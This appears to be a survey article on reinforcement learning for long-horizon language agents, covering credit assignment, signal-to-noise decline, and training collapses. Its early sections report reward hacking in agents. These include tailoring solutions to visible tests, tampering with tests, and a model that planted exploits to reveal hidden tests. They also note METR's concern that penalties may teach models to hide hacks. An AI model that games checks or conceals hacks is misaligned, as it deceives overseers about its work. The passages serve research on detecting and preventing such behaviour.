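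*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Meng, 2026), an earlier version of this work, reported rates of hacking on question answering, simulated household and science tasks, and web tasks. The automatically measured rate fell from 7.2% to 3.9%. People who audited the outputs estimated 8.1% for a comparison method that received the same information and 4.6% for the new method, so the automatic measure probably missed some hacks. Besides the new form of credit, the method used intermediate rewards and directly limited behaviours such as skipping verification and tampering with tools, so its rates don't describe outcome-only training and the drop can't be attributed to the credit estimates alone. The rates are also provisional, because the later version of the paper changed both the tasks and the main measures.

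### Better checks and what they miss

Hidden tests catch special-casing, as they did with the compiler, and also more ordinary failures. In another *SpecBench* task, agents built a database by writing separate code for each type of command. Each part passed its visible tests, but the database failed when a hidden test combined several commands in one query. *SpecBench* finds that such failures are more common than deliberate exploits. But hidden tests cover only the cases their writers thought of, and they can't detect a copied solution that is correct. They also have to stay hidden. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

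Checking the environment's final state can catch both missing results and unwanted changes, such as the unapproved hotel booking that the *ThinkingBox* check caught. But someone has to specify which records must stay the same. The final state also doesn't show whether the agent read a private file, or changed a setting and later restored it.

Another option is to make hacking harder. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and verified intermediate steps. Across all models and tasks, hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8% while task success barely changed. But these models had already been trained, and a model trained in the stricter environment would have thousands of attempts to find the remaining gaps. *The Verification Horizon* examined training episodes of Qwen-Turbo in an environment with such protections. An automated review found that 30% of the episodes tailored the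 solution to the visible tests and 3.7% tampered with the tests. These two groups succeeded 51.6% and 47.3% of the time, respectively, compared with 60% overall. The lower rates suggest that the shortcuts no longer helped, but they may also reflect agents using shortcuts mainly on hard tasks. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a shortcut could still earn a positive advantage on those tasks.

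Penalties can discourage side effects that a final check does not measure. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, penalties reduced unsupported claims without lowering the success rate. However, penalties apply only to behaviour that someone has listed and can detect. METR warns that penalising detected hacks may teach a model to hide them. It suggests using the detector to find and fix weaknesses in the scoring code instead, but this still depends on noticing the hack.

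*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tries to reduce hacking without listing every hack in advance. Its model writes both a solution to a number puzzle and the test for that solution, so it can pass by writing a test that accepts anything. The researchers also ran the solutions on a separate, trustworthy test, and defined the hack rate as the gap between the model's scores on its own tests and on the trustworthy one. They trained a second model to distinguish the first model's outputs from human-style example solutions, and rewarded outputs that resembled the examples. Hacking increased briefly around step 30, then fell back to near zero, probably because the second model had learned to recognise it. This worked even though 10% of the examples contained hacks. But the method depends on examples of good behaviour. If most of them had contained the same hack, the second model could have rewarded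 it.

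## Why should the learning signal weaken as episodes lengthen?

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and any wrong step makes the attempt fail. If the steps are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability $P = p^n$. With $p = 0.9$, the agent completes 35% of 10-step tasks, 0.5% of 50-step tasks and 0.003% of 100-step tasks. The agent is equally good at each step, but the longer tasks give outcome-only training far fewer successes to learn from.

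Under a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns from a task only when a group of attempts contains both a success and a failure. Among $G$ independent attempts, the chance that all succeed is $P^G$ and the chance that all fail is $(1-P)^G$. The chance of an informative group is therefore

$$1 - P^G - (1-P)^G$$

For the agent with $p = 0.9$, this gives:

| Steps in the task | Success rate of one attempt | Chance that 8 attempts are informative | Attempts needed for an 80% chance | Steps in all those attempts |
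|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 97% | 4 | 40 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4% | 312 | 15,600 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.02% | about 60,600 | about 6 million |

When the success rate $P$ is low, a group needs about $1.6/P$ attempts to have an 80% chance of being mixed, meaning that it contains both successes and failures. *Explore More, Drift Less* uses a similar approximation to choose its group size. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, a group of 8 has a 34% chance of being mixed, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance. The paper treats the result as a minimum, because the formula assumes independent attempts and a small trial run gives only a rough estimate of $P$. If entropy collapse makes the attempts more alike, mixed groups become rarer than the formula predicts.

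A group with a single success also gives a poor signal, because the update depends mostly on one attempt. In a group of 312, the success gets an advantage of about +17.6 and each failure gets about −0.06.

Verifier errors also do more harm when successes are rare. Suppose the verifier wrongly passes one failed attempt in a thousand. The share of passed attempts that are actually failures then rises from about 16% at 50 steps to about 97% at 100 steps, where training mostly reinforces failures.

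The signal also vanishes as the success rate approaches 100%. A group of 8 attempts at a task with a 95% success rate is informative only 34% of the time, the same as at 5%. This makes it hard to turn a fairly reliable agent into a very reliable one through training. For such an agent, longer tasks can be more informative. At 99.9% reliability per step ($p = 0.999$), a group of 8 is informative 8% of the time on a 10-step task, 55% at 100 steps and 97% at 1,000. A group is most likely to be informative when half of all attempts succeed, which happens at about 7 steps for $p = 0.9$, 69 for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$.

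### Signal and noise in the update

An informative group may still produce a very noisy update. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses the policy gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average update divided by the standard deviation of updates across episodes. Averaging over $N$ episodes multiplies this ratio by $\sqrt{N}$, so if the ratio for a single episode halves, an equally reliable update needs four times as many episodes.

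Their Theorem 5.1 rests on a simplified model of an episode:

- The agent has $n$ subtasks and attempts each of them once, in its own turn.
- If it has completed everything a subtask depends on, it completes that subtask with a fixed probability $p$, which is below 1 and does not change with $n$.
- The turns are independent, apart from these dependencies.
- The update uses the raw reward, without subtracting a baseline.

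Two kinds of task mark the extremes. In one, the agent solves $n$ separate Countdown puzzles. In the other, it applies $n$ operations to a matrix, each to the result of the previous one. The theorem gives the following growth rates for the ratio, leaving out constant factors:

| Reward | Separate puzzles | Matrix operations in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for the whole episode | $p^{n/2}$ | $p^{n/2}$ |
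| Share of subtasks completed, applied to every turn | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Separate reward for each turn | $\sqrt{n}$ | constant |

The first row follows from a short calculation. Let $x_t$ be the contribution of turn $t$ to the update, measured along any one direction in the space of parameters, before the reward multiplies it. On its own, $x_t$ averages zero. But it is correlated with success in that turn, and its average becomes $\mu$ if one counts it only when the turn succeeds and as zero otherwise. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the whole update is the sum of the $x_t$ when every turn succeeds, and zero otherwise. For turn $t$ to contribute, the other $n-1$ turns must succeed as well, so the average update is

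$$n\mu p^{n-1}$$

This is $\mu$ times the slope of $p^n$, or how fast the success rate rises as the agent improves at each step. The variance is of order $n^2p^{n-2}$. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore of order

$$\frac{n^2p^{2n-2}}{n^2p^{n-2}} = p^n$$

and its square root is $p^{n/2}$.

The same result holds for a biased coin that lands heads with a small probability $P$. The number of heads per toss has mean $P$ and standard deviation about $\sqrt{P}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is about $\sqrt{P}$. Almost every toss comes up tails, so the estimate depends on how many heads happen to turn up. Training needs roughly $1/P$ episodes for the signal to match the noise. If each step succeeds with probability $p = 0.9$, that is about 3 episodes at 10 steps, 194 at 50 and 38,000 at 100.

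The theorem omits a baseline, but adding one would hardly change this conclusion. When successes are rare, a baseline equal to the average reward is almost zero, so subtracting it leaves the exponential decline in place. The assumption that one error makes the whole episode fail matters more, because it implies that every step of a successful episode was correct. The theorem therefore accounts only for the effect of rare successes, and not for the further noise from mistakes and detours in real successful episodes.

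With partial credit, where the reward is the share of subtasks completed, almost every episode provides some signal, and the ratio falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, even if the verifier still runs only once, at the end. Training on episodes ten times as long then requires about ten times as many of them, not exponentially more. The exponential decline therefore comes from the all-or-nothing reward rather than its delay. The ratio still falls with partial credit because each turn's contribution is multiplied by a reward that mostly reflects luck in the other turns. This comparison assumes that completing more subtasks is progress toward completing them all.

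A separate reward for each turn removes the noise from the other turns. With separate puzzles, a longer episode then provides more practice, and the ratio improves. With matrix operations, the ratio stays constant, but late turns get little signal. An agent with $p = 0.9$ completes about nine operations on average before its first error, whether the task has 50 or 100, and it earns the reward for operation 100 in only 0.003% of episodes. Practice on the early operations helps with the later ones if they all need the same skill, but if operation 100 needs a skill of its own, the agent can hardly learn it until it makes fewer errors on the earlier operations.

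The two partial-credit rows also depend on how the subtasks are connected. One of the worst cases is a task in which a chain of prerequisites leads to many subtasks that all become available at once. Most episodes then fail early, while a few collect most of the credit. The ratio can fall to $\sqrt{\log n}/n$ when all turns share the credit and to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when each turn has its own, but neither decline is exponential. In training runs on both kinds of task, Fu and colleagues found that the disadvantage of pass-or-fail rewards also grew with $n$.

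### At most one bit per episode

Information theory gives a different reason to expect slower learning from long episodes. John Schulman sets it out in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). A policy-gradient update multiplies a direction, which comes from the text the agent wrote, by the advantage. Only the advantage depends on the verdict. If $U$ is the update and $R$ is the unknown rule that determines the reward, then

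$$I(U; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage})$$

The left side is the information that the update carries about the rule, given the current model and its past training. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable the advantage is. With a pass-or-fail reward and a fixed baseline, the advantage can take only two values, so its entropy is at most one bit, however long the episode is.

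In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information reinforcement learning and pretraining provide. He estimates that each token of pretraining text provides at most 16 bits at first and about 3 bits for most of training, while a reasoning episode of more than 10,000 tokens provides less than one bit in total. For agents on tasks like METR's, he guesses that an episode takes about a million output tokens, again for less than one bit. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

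A verdict carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of $P$, it carries

$$-P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

bits. For the agent with $p = 0.9$, this is 0.93 bits at 10 steps, 0.05 at 50 and 0.0004 at 100. A longer episode therefore costs more to run and, once failure is almost certain, also reveals less.

If outcome rewards provide so little information, a model should need little room to store what it learns. Schulman tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's parameters and trains small matrices added to them. His mathematics run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible version, has about 3 million trainable parameters on Llama-3.1-8B, and the model learned as well with it as when all its parameters were trained. LoRA also matched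 full training in a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base. In supervised training, by contrast, low-rank versions fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

These results support the claim that outcome-only training needs little capacity. They are weaker evidence that a shortage of information limits learning, because a simple skill may need few parameters no matter how detailed the reward is. The experiments did not test how learning changes with episode length.

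Large improvements are possible despite the information limit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, so its outcome rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, yet its AIME score rose steeply. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, describes reinforcement learning's continuing success as a puzzle for this argument.

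One possible answer is that selecting a strategy takes far less information than specifying one. If a pretrained model already produces a thousand different strategies, ten bits are enough to identify one of them, while writing it out might take thousands of bits. This fits the evidence that outcome rewards mainly strengthen and combine abilities the model already has. The limit on information per episode becomes serious when every strategy the model tries fails, because the advantages then have zero entropy, as Thinking Machines Lab points out.

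Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that models may not absorb all the information available in either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others. A verdict always concerns the task, while much of the information in pretraining text is trivial, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Partial credit could raise the limit, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way.

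Schulman adds that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An agent that also learned to predict its environment could learn much more from each episode. A software agent may read hundreds of lines of error messages and test output, but training usually masks tool results out of the loss, so the agent doesn't learn to predict them.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information will reduce the breadth of what models learn more than the depth, so gains will stay close to the trained tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results fit this, since its score on software bugs barely rose. But a model trained only on nested string functions also improved at Countdown, provided it could already do the arithmetic. Neither result separates the effect of scarce information from that of the choice of training tasks.

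### Could a better algorithm recover the missing credit?

The limits so far apply to policy gradients, which don't identify which steps mattered, and another learner could do more with the same data. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision as a setting in which the learner sees the whole episode but gets no labels for individual steps. Such a learner can judge a step only by comparing the outcomes of episodes in which that step differs. In the example with $p = 0.9$, getting a given step right raises the success rate from zero to $p^{n-1}$, which is 39% at 10 steps, 0.6% at 50 and 0.003% at 100. At 100 steps, the learner needs a very large number of episodes to detect the difference.

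In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, which rewards each step, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Given a fixed collection of episodes labelled only with their total rewards, their method looks for step rewards that add up to the total in each episode. Suppose an episode with steps A and B has a total of 1, another with B and C has a total of 0, and a third with A and C has a total of 1. These totals are enough to determine that A is worth 1 and that B and C are worth 0.

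With $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, the error in estimating how well a policy $\pi$ would perform is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures how well the data cover what $\pi$ would do. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often $\pi$ would take that action in that situation to how often the data contain it. If $C$ stays the same, a task ten times as long requires about 1,000 times as many episodes, which is a steep increase but not an exponential one.

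The advance is to measure coverage one action at a time rather than by whole episodes. Suppose an episode consists of 50 two-way choices, none of which affects the situations that follow, and the data come from choosing at random. Each option appears half the time, so the largest per-action ratio is 2. But any particular sequence of 50 choices appears on average only once in $2^{50}$ episodes, so a ratio based on whole episodes would be about a quadrillion.

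Coverage is much worse when every step depends on the ones before. In the task with $n$ dependent steps, a perfect agent always gets every step right, including the last, while the agent that collected the data does so with probability $p^n$. $C$ is therefore at least $1/p^n$, or about 38,000 for $p = 0.9$ and 100 steps, so the amount of data needed can again grow exponentially with $n$. Step labels would not solve this, because hardly any episode in the data contains a correct final step to label. The theorem therefore limits how much worse outcome supervision can be than process supervision, but both may fail on the same data.

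With language models, if the situation includes all the text so far, two long episodes almost never share a situation, so coverage by action is no better than coverage by whole episode. The result is useful only if the learner can treat different texts as the same situation. For example, two proofs of the same lemma leave the rest of a mathematics problem unchanged. Fu and colleagues base their method on this idea.

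The theorem also concerns a fixed set of episodes, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones. Step rewards can therefore also help by making early steps more reliable, so later episodes get further and provide data about later steps.

Jia and colleagues also prove that when a learner can continue an episode from any point and check how it ends, the advantage of each step can serve as an optimal process reward. The learner can estimate this advantage from the continuations, so final verdicts can supply credit for individual steps if developers run enough extra attempts. Meng and colleagues estimated the credit for their search agent's decisions in a similar way. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap observed in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than from outcome supervision itself. This is plausible for GRPO, which gives every step in an attempt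 the same credit.

Polynomial factors can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that training a verifier to judge $n$-step chains of reasoning takes more examples with only final answers than with step labels, by a factor of $n/\log n$, because the learner has to search for the faulty step. That factor is about 6.7 for 20-step chains and 21.7 for 100-step chains. According to the paper, this is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result, since $n/\log n$ grows more slowly than $n$.

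### How many steps must succeed?

A long episode may contain only a few steps that have to succeed. Zhang counts 20 to 100 steps in a competition mathematics solution, about the same as the number of turns in a SWE-bench episode that uses ten times as many tokens. Many of these turns are routine, such as opening a file or formatting an output, while a few choices determine most of the result. If only 10 of 100 steps can ruin the task, an agent that gets each of those 10 right 90% of the time succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 0.003% if all 100 steps had to succeed at the same rate.

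Zhang's survey gives two views of how length affects noise. One passage roughly calculates that the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the number of turns. A later passage says that the variance "does not obey a universal horizon-only multiplier", because it also depends on the baseline, the episodes the agent produces and how the contributions of different actions are correlated. The later view is more convincing. In Fu and colleagues' theorem, the same increase in turns can make the signal collapse, weaken slowly, stay constant or improve, depending on the reward and on how the subtasks are connected.

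Agents can also correct their mistakes, which the theorem rules out by allowing only one attempt at each subtask. Suppose the agent with $p = 0.9$ can retry a step once if it notices an error. Over 100 steps, this changes the success rate as follows:

| Errors the agent notices | Success rate per step | Success rate over 100 steps | Attempts for an 80% chance of an informative group |
|---|---|---|---|
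| None | 90% | 0.003% | about 60,600 |
| Half | 94.5% | 0.35% | 460 |
| All | 99% | 37% | 4 |

The retries lengthen the episode but also make the signal much stronger. This may help explain how DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept improving while its responses grew longer, since some of the extra text checked and revised earlier work.

An agent can also learn to notice errors from the outcome reward. If the agent in the last row makes a mistake at one step, it still succeeds in about 33% of episodes when it retries the step, but never when it misses the mistake. That difference is large enough to detect with relatively few attempts, provided the agent already checks its work sometimes.

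Retries don't help with errors that the agent can't detect or undo, so the $n$ in $p^n$ is the number of opportunities for such errors. A debugging session of hundreds of thousands of tokens may contain few of these opportunities, while an episode with 50 irreversible payments contains at least 50.

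## Where does training stall in practice?

In many training runs, the reward rises and then falls abruptly, sometimes even when episodes last only a few turns. Rare successes can't be the only problem, because on their own they would only make long tasks slower to learn.

### Sudden reward collapse

*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and PPO on two tasks. In the first, an agent answers questions with a search engine in at most 4 turns. The answer determines 80% of the reward and the format 20%. The second, TextCraft, is a text game modelled on Minecraft. The agent has up to 30 turns to craft an item, and the reward is pass or fail. The models were Qwen2.5-Instruct with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and each made eight attempts per task.

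On the search task, the larger model's reward collapsed suddenly under GRPO. Under PPO it rose more slowly, because the critic first had to learn to predict success, but it remained stable. GRPO was stable when episodes were short and became unstable as they grew longer. The final scores, in per cent, hardly reflect this:

| Method | Search, 3B | Search, 7B | TextCraft, 3B | TextCraft, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
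| Starting model | 9.9 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 42.0 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 40.5 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| GRPO | 34.7 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 87.0 |

Jiang and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 50 steps and reported the best one, so a run could collapse and still get a good score. The collapse does show up in how much the scores varied between runs, which was about 3.6 points under GRPO and 1.5 under PPO over three runs with the larger search model.

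Jiang and colleagues attribute the instability to GRPO's baseline, which is the same at every turn. The agent's real chance of success changes during an episode, rising after a useful search and falling after a useless one. If $b$ is the baseline and $b^*$ is the best possible baseline at that point, the mismatch adds

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\big]\,(b-b^*)^2$$

to the variance of the update, where $g$ is the parameter change that would make the chosen action more likely.

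Suppose an agent solves a question in half of its attempts, so GRPO's baseline is 0.5. In one attempt, the first searches fail and the chance of success drops to 5%. The reward minus the baseline is then either +0.5 or −0.5, so its average square is 0.25. The average square would be 0.0475 with a baseline of 0.05, and 0.05 with no baseline. GRPO's baseline therefore makes the update about five times noisier here than having none.

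Jiang and colleagues measured the mismatch by grouping points in different search episodes where the agent had seen identical tool results. They then estimated the chance of success from each point. The gap between these estimates and the fixed baseline could grow much larger as the turn limit rose. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that the mismatch triggers the collapse, since PPO differs from GRPO in more than its baseline. They also suspect that rare tokens, such as meaningless or repeated text after several rounds of tool output, cause very large parameter changes.

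A reward that is always 0 or 1 never has a variance above 0.25, so their claim that the variance of an action's final reward can grow exponentially with the horizon doesn't apply to pass-or-fail rewards. The signal, however, can shrink exponentially with the horizon when every step has to succeed.

GRPO raised the smaller model's success rate on TextCraft from 14% to 81%, even though TextCraft allowed more than seven times as many turns as the search task. This is evidence against a simple limit on the number of turns beyond which training stalls.

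### The echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, found a collapse in which the agent's reasoning becomes repetitive. They trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on three small tasks:

- Bandit, a single choice between options with uncertain payoffs.
- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes and can't undo a bad push.
- Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent sometimes slips and moves in an unintended direction.

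A 3-billion-parameter model trained on WebShop, the simulated shopping task. Episodes had at most 5 turns and 10 actions, and each update used 16 attempts at each of 8 tasks. The reward was the total collected over the episode, minus 0.1 for a badly formatted response.

Performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training on Bandit, the agent reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names might mean and how much reward each might give. Later, its responses were nearly all the same. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap, because the model keeps training on its own increasingly similar text. They suggest that training strengthened shortcuts that had earned a reward early on, while suppressing everything else.

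The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task often fell before the average reward did, which gave an early warning. When PPO trained the agent on Frozen Lake, the spread fell sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not collapse until step 90. On Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, and the average reward peaked at step 120. A sudden jump in the size of the updates came last, at about step 170 on Bandit, and runs were unlikely to recover after such jumps. On Sokoban there was no early warning, because the spread and the average fell together near step 10.

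Wang and colleagues tested whether the narrow spread in rewards contributes to the collapse by training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping three-quarters of the tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it.

Long episodes can't be the main cause of collapse, because training also collapsed on Bandit, which has only one turn. The 32-billion-parameter AppWorld agent described earlier improved in episodes of up to 40 turns. PPO collapsed later than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, where random slips probably make success hard for PPO's critic to predict. Neither algorithm collapsed on WebShop, where the larger model started with a high reward.

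### Entropy collapse and varied but empty reasoning

After entropy collapse, an agent rarely tries alternatives. Suppose an agent can follow plan A or plan B, and training has led it to choose plan A 99% of the time. A group of eight attempts then includes plan B only about 8% of the time, so the agent gets little practice with plan B, even if practice would make it the better plan.

Developers therefore monitor entropy during training, but falling entropy may just mean that the agent has become good at the task. In *RAGEN*, entropy declined steadily in a successful run, while rapid rises or erratic changes often accompanied collapse.

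High entropy is no guarantee of good reasoning either, as Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found with agents that took at most five turns. They split the variety of an agent's reasoning into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$X$ is the model's full input before a turn, and $Z$ is the reasoning it then generates. Ordinary entropy metrics track $H(Z \mid X)$, which measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input.

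An agent playing Sokoban might write "I should move the box closer to the target" in twenty different wordings, but use the same twenty for every board. The entropy of its reasoning given the board, $H(Z \mid X)$, is then high, while the mutual information between the board and the reasoning, $I(X;Z)$, is near zero. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

To detect reasoning that ignores its input, researchers compute how probable the model finds a piece of reasoning after each input in the batch. If the reasoning depends on its input, it should be most probable after the input that produced it. In a batch of 64, reasoning that ignores the input would pass this test only 1.56% of the time. One version of the measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final performance, which is only moderate, but entropy's correlation had the wrong sign, at −0.11 to −0.14.

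They attribute this to the reward becoming too weak compared with the other terms in the training objective. They sorted tasks into six groups by how much the rewards varied between attempts. The reward's contribution to the update grew with this variation, while the contribution from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus (a reward for varied text) was the same size in all six groups. When attempts at a task all score about the same, the KL penalty and the bonus determine most of the update.

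This is convincing for the entropy bonus, which encourages varied text whatever the task, but less so for the KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward a reference model whose reasoning does depend on the input. Long episodes may contribute indirectly, because rewards vary little on tasks that an agent almost always fails.

### Episodes that end before the verdict

An agent can also run out of context before it answers. Whether it does depends on the model and its software as well as the task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes a long horizon, where a task needs many steps, from a long context, where a model can read a lot of text at once. A task with 50 searches can fit in a short context if the software deletes old results.

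Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to search the live web, with 16 attempts per question. A language model graded each answer with partial credit, in steps of a quarter. An answer that earned any credit received a bonus of up to 15% for tool calls. The reward also included penalties for bad formatting and repetition.

They compared limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. In both cases, the software kept the agent's own reasoning but removed all except the last five tool results. A third run had the larger limit and kept every result. The scores, in per cent, were:

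| Training | Valid answers | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 87.6 | 51.1 | 32.0 | 36.4 |
| 64,000 tokens, old results removed | 67.0 | 22.8 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| 128,000 tokens, all results kept | 96.0 | 49.6 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| 128,000 tokens, old results removed | 99.9 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 38.5 |

With the smaller limit, many episodes kept reaching the maximum length. Responses then became much shorter, the agent used its tools less, and both reward and entropy fell to nearly zero. The trained model scored far below the starting model, although part of this gap may come from a smaller limit during testing.

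The agent probably learned to search less because of the limit. Suppose a question needs 30 searches and each adds 3,000 tokens. A thorough attempt needs 90,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit, so it is cut off and gets no reward. An attempt that guesses after five searches might be right 5% of the time. Since only the guesses succeed, training reinforces guessing, and the agent stops collecting the evidence it needs.

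When the software removed old results, the agent's final context in tests was at most about 28,000 tokens in 95% of episodes, which would fit easily within the 64,000-token limit. The limit may have counted all the text in an episode, including results the software had already removed. If so, the failure came partly from how the developers counted tokens.

A larger limit wasn't enough by itself. When the agent kept every result, its reward stayed flat throughout training, even though 96% of its answers were valid. Nong and colleagues suggest that outdated and repetitive results interfered with later searches. Consistent with this, the agent averaged 55 tool calls per episode when old results were removed and 30 when all results were kept. However, removing results can lose evidence in very long episodes. In 11 of the 55 test episodes where the software removed a result containing evidence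 for the answer, the agent had not recorded that evidence. All 11 had more than 40 tool calls.

Software agents may need even higher limits. Zhang cites a SWE-bench setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy jumped after DeepSeek doubled the model's maximum response length, which suggests that a limit can hold back pure reasoning too.

### Answers that depend on several passages

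A model can have all the text it needs and still not learn to find the right parts. *LONGRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026) studied this with about 46,000 questions on texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, which included books, scientific papers and code. The model reads the whole text at once, lists the passages it considers relevant and then answers. This all happens in one turn, so the study covers long contexts but not long series of interactions.

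Their Proposition 1 explains why a reward for the answer teaches the choice of passages poorly. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model selects a necessary passage $j$, and let $s_j$ be the score that controls this probability. Then

$$0 \le \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ans}}]}{\partial s_j} \le p_j(1-p_j)\,\bar\delta_j\,\Pr(\mathcal{E}_j)$$

$r_{\text{ans}}$ is the reward for the answer, $\bar\delta_j$ is the most that passage $j$ can add to it, and $\mathcal{E}_j$ is the event that the model has also selected the other passages that make passage $j$ useful. If $\mathcal{E}_j$ is rare, selecting passage $j$ almost never changes the reward. Chen and colleagues call this the vanishing grounding gradient, where grounding means finding the evidence for an answer.

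Suppose an answer needs four passages, and the model selects each independently with a probability of 10% and earns a reward of 1 only if it selects all four. The slope of the expected reward with respect to one passage's logit is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1^3$, or 0.00009. A separate reward of 1 for each correct passage would add $0.1 \times 0.9$, or 0.09, which is a thousand times as much. But if the model already selects each passage 80% of the time, the slope from the answer reward alone is about 0.08, and the problem largely disappears.

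The number of passages and the model's starting ability therefore matter more than the length of the text. A longer text makes learning harder mainly if it makes each passage harder to find. The effect is also weaker if the model can often answer from part of the evidence.

Chen and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, with eight attempts per question. One version rewarded only the answer. The other added a reward for choosing the right passages:

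$$r_{\text{ctx}} = 0.1\,F + 0.9\,r_{\text{ans}}F$$

$F$ is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of necessary passages the model found with the share of its choices that were necessary, and gives more weight to the first. Most of this added reward depends on a correct answer, but the first term gives some credit for good passages even when the answer is wrong. The resulting accuracies, in per cent, were:

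| Model and benchmark | Before training | Imitation | Answer reward | Answer and passage rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RULER-QA | 62.8 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M, RULER-QA | 65.0 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M, RULER-QA | 75.2 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 88.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench v2 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M, LongBench v2 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
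| Qwen2.5-14B-1M, LongBench v2 | 40.2 | 39.6 | 39.8 | 46.5 |

RULER-QA consists of artificial questions that require several facts, while LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions on realistic documents. All versions of a given model trained on the same questions. The answer reward alone helped a little in some cases but slightly lowered the largest model's scores. The passage reward improved every score.

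In a further comparison, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving only when it was trained with both rewards. With the answer reward alone, the share of necessary passages that the model found soon stopped rising, and the answer reward then levelled off. With the passage reward alone, the model found the passages and at first improved quickly on LongBench v2, but its score later fell.

These runs support the proposition, since the model could learn to find passages once it was directly rewarded for doing so. They don't show that the model would never have learned this from the answer reward alone. Training made one pass through the questions, only about 90 batches of 512, and learning from a very weak signal might take far more batches.

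### Slow episodes and outdated attempts

Long episodes also slow training. The simplest training loop waits until every attempt in a batch has finished, so if most attempts take ten minutes and one takes an hour, the whole batch takes an hour.

Asynchronous training reduces the wait by updating the model on completed groups while other attempts continue. But GRPO still needs every attempt in a group to finish before it can compute the group's average. If 5% of attempts are very slow, a group of 8 has a 34% chance of containing at least one slow attempt, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance. Larger groups help when successes are rare, but they are also more likely to cause delays.

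In *SANDMAN*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured these delays in 122 coding-agent training runs at Amazon. The runs created 3.1 million sandboxes (isolated environments where agents run code and tests) in two weeks. Most runs used eight processors to update the model and eight to generate attempts. Although the runs used asynchronous training, the learner spent 65 to 78% of its time waiting for data in three of the four sets of runs.

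Starting the sandboxes caused little of this delay. Yan and colleagues identified the attempt that ended each wait across 3,734 learner steps. Getting a sandbox for the agent took at most 0.9% of the learner's time, while running the tests took 8 to 11% with one set of tests and 38% with two. In two sets of runs, sandboxes sat idle for 74 to 91% of their lifetime while the model generated its next action. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from the model generating text, which faster sandboxes would not speed up.

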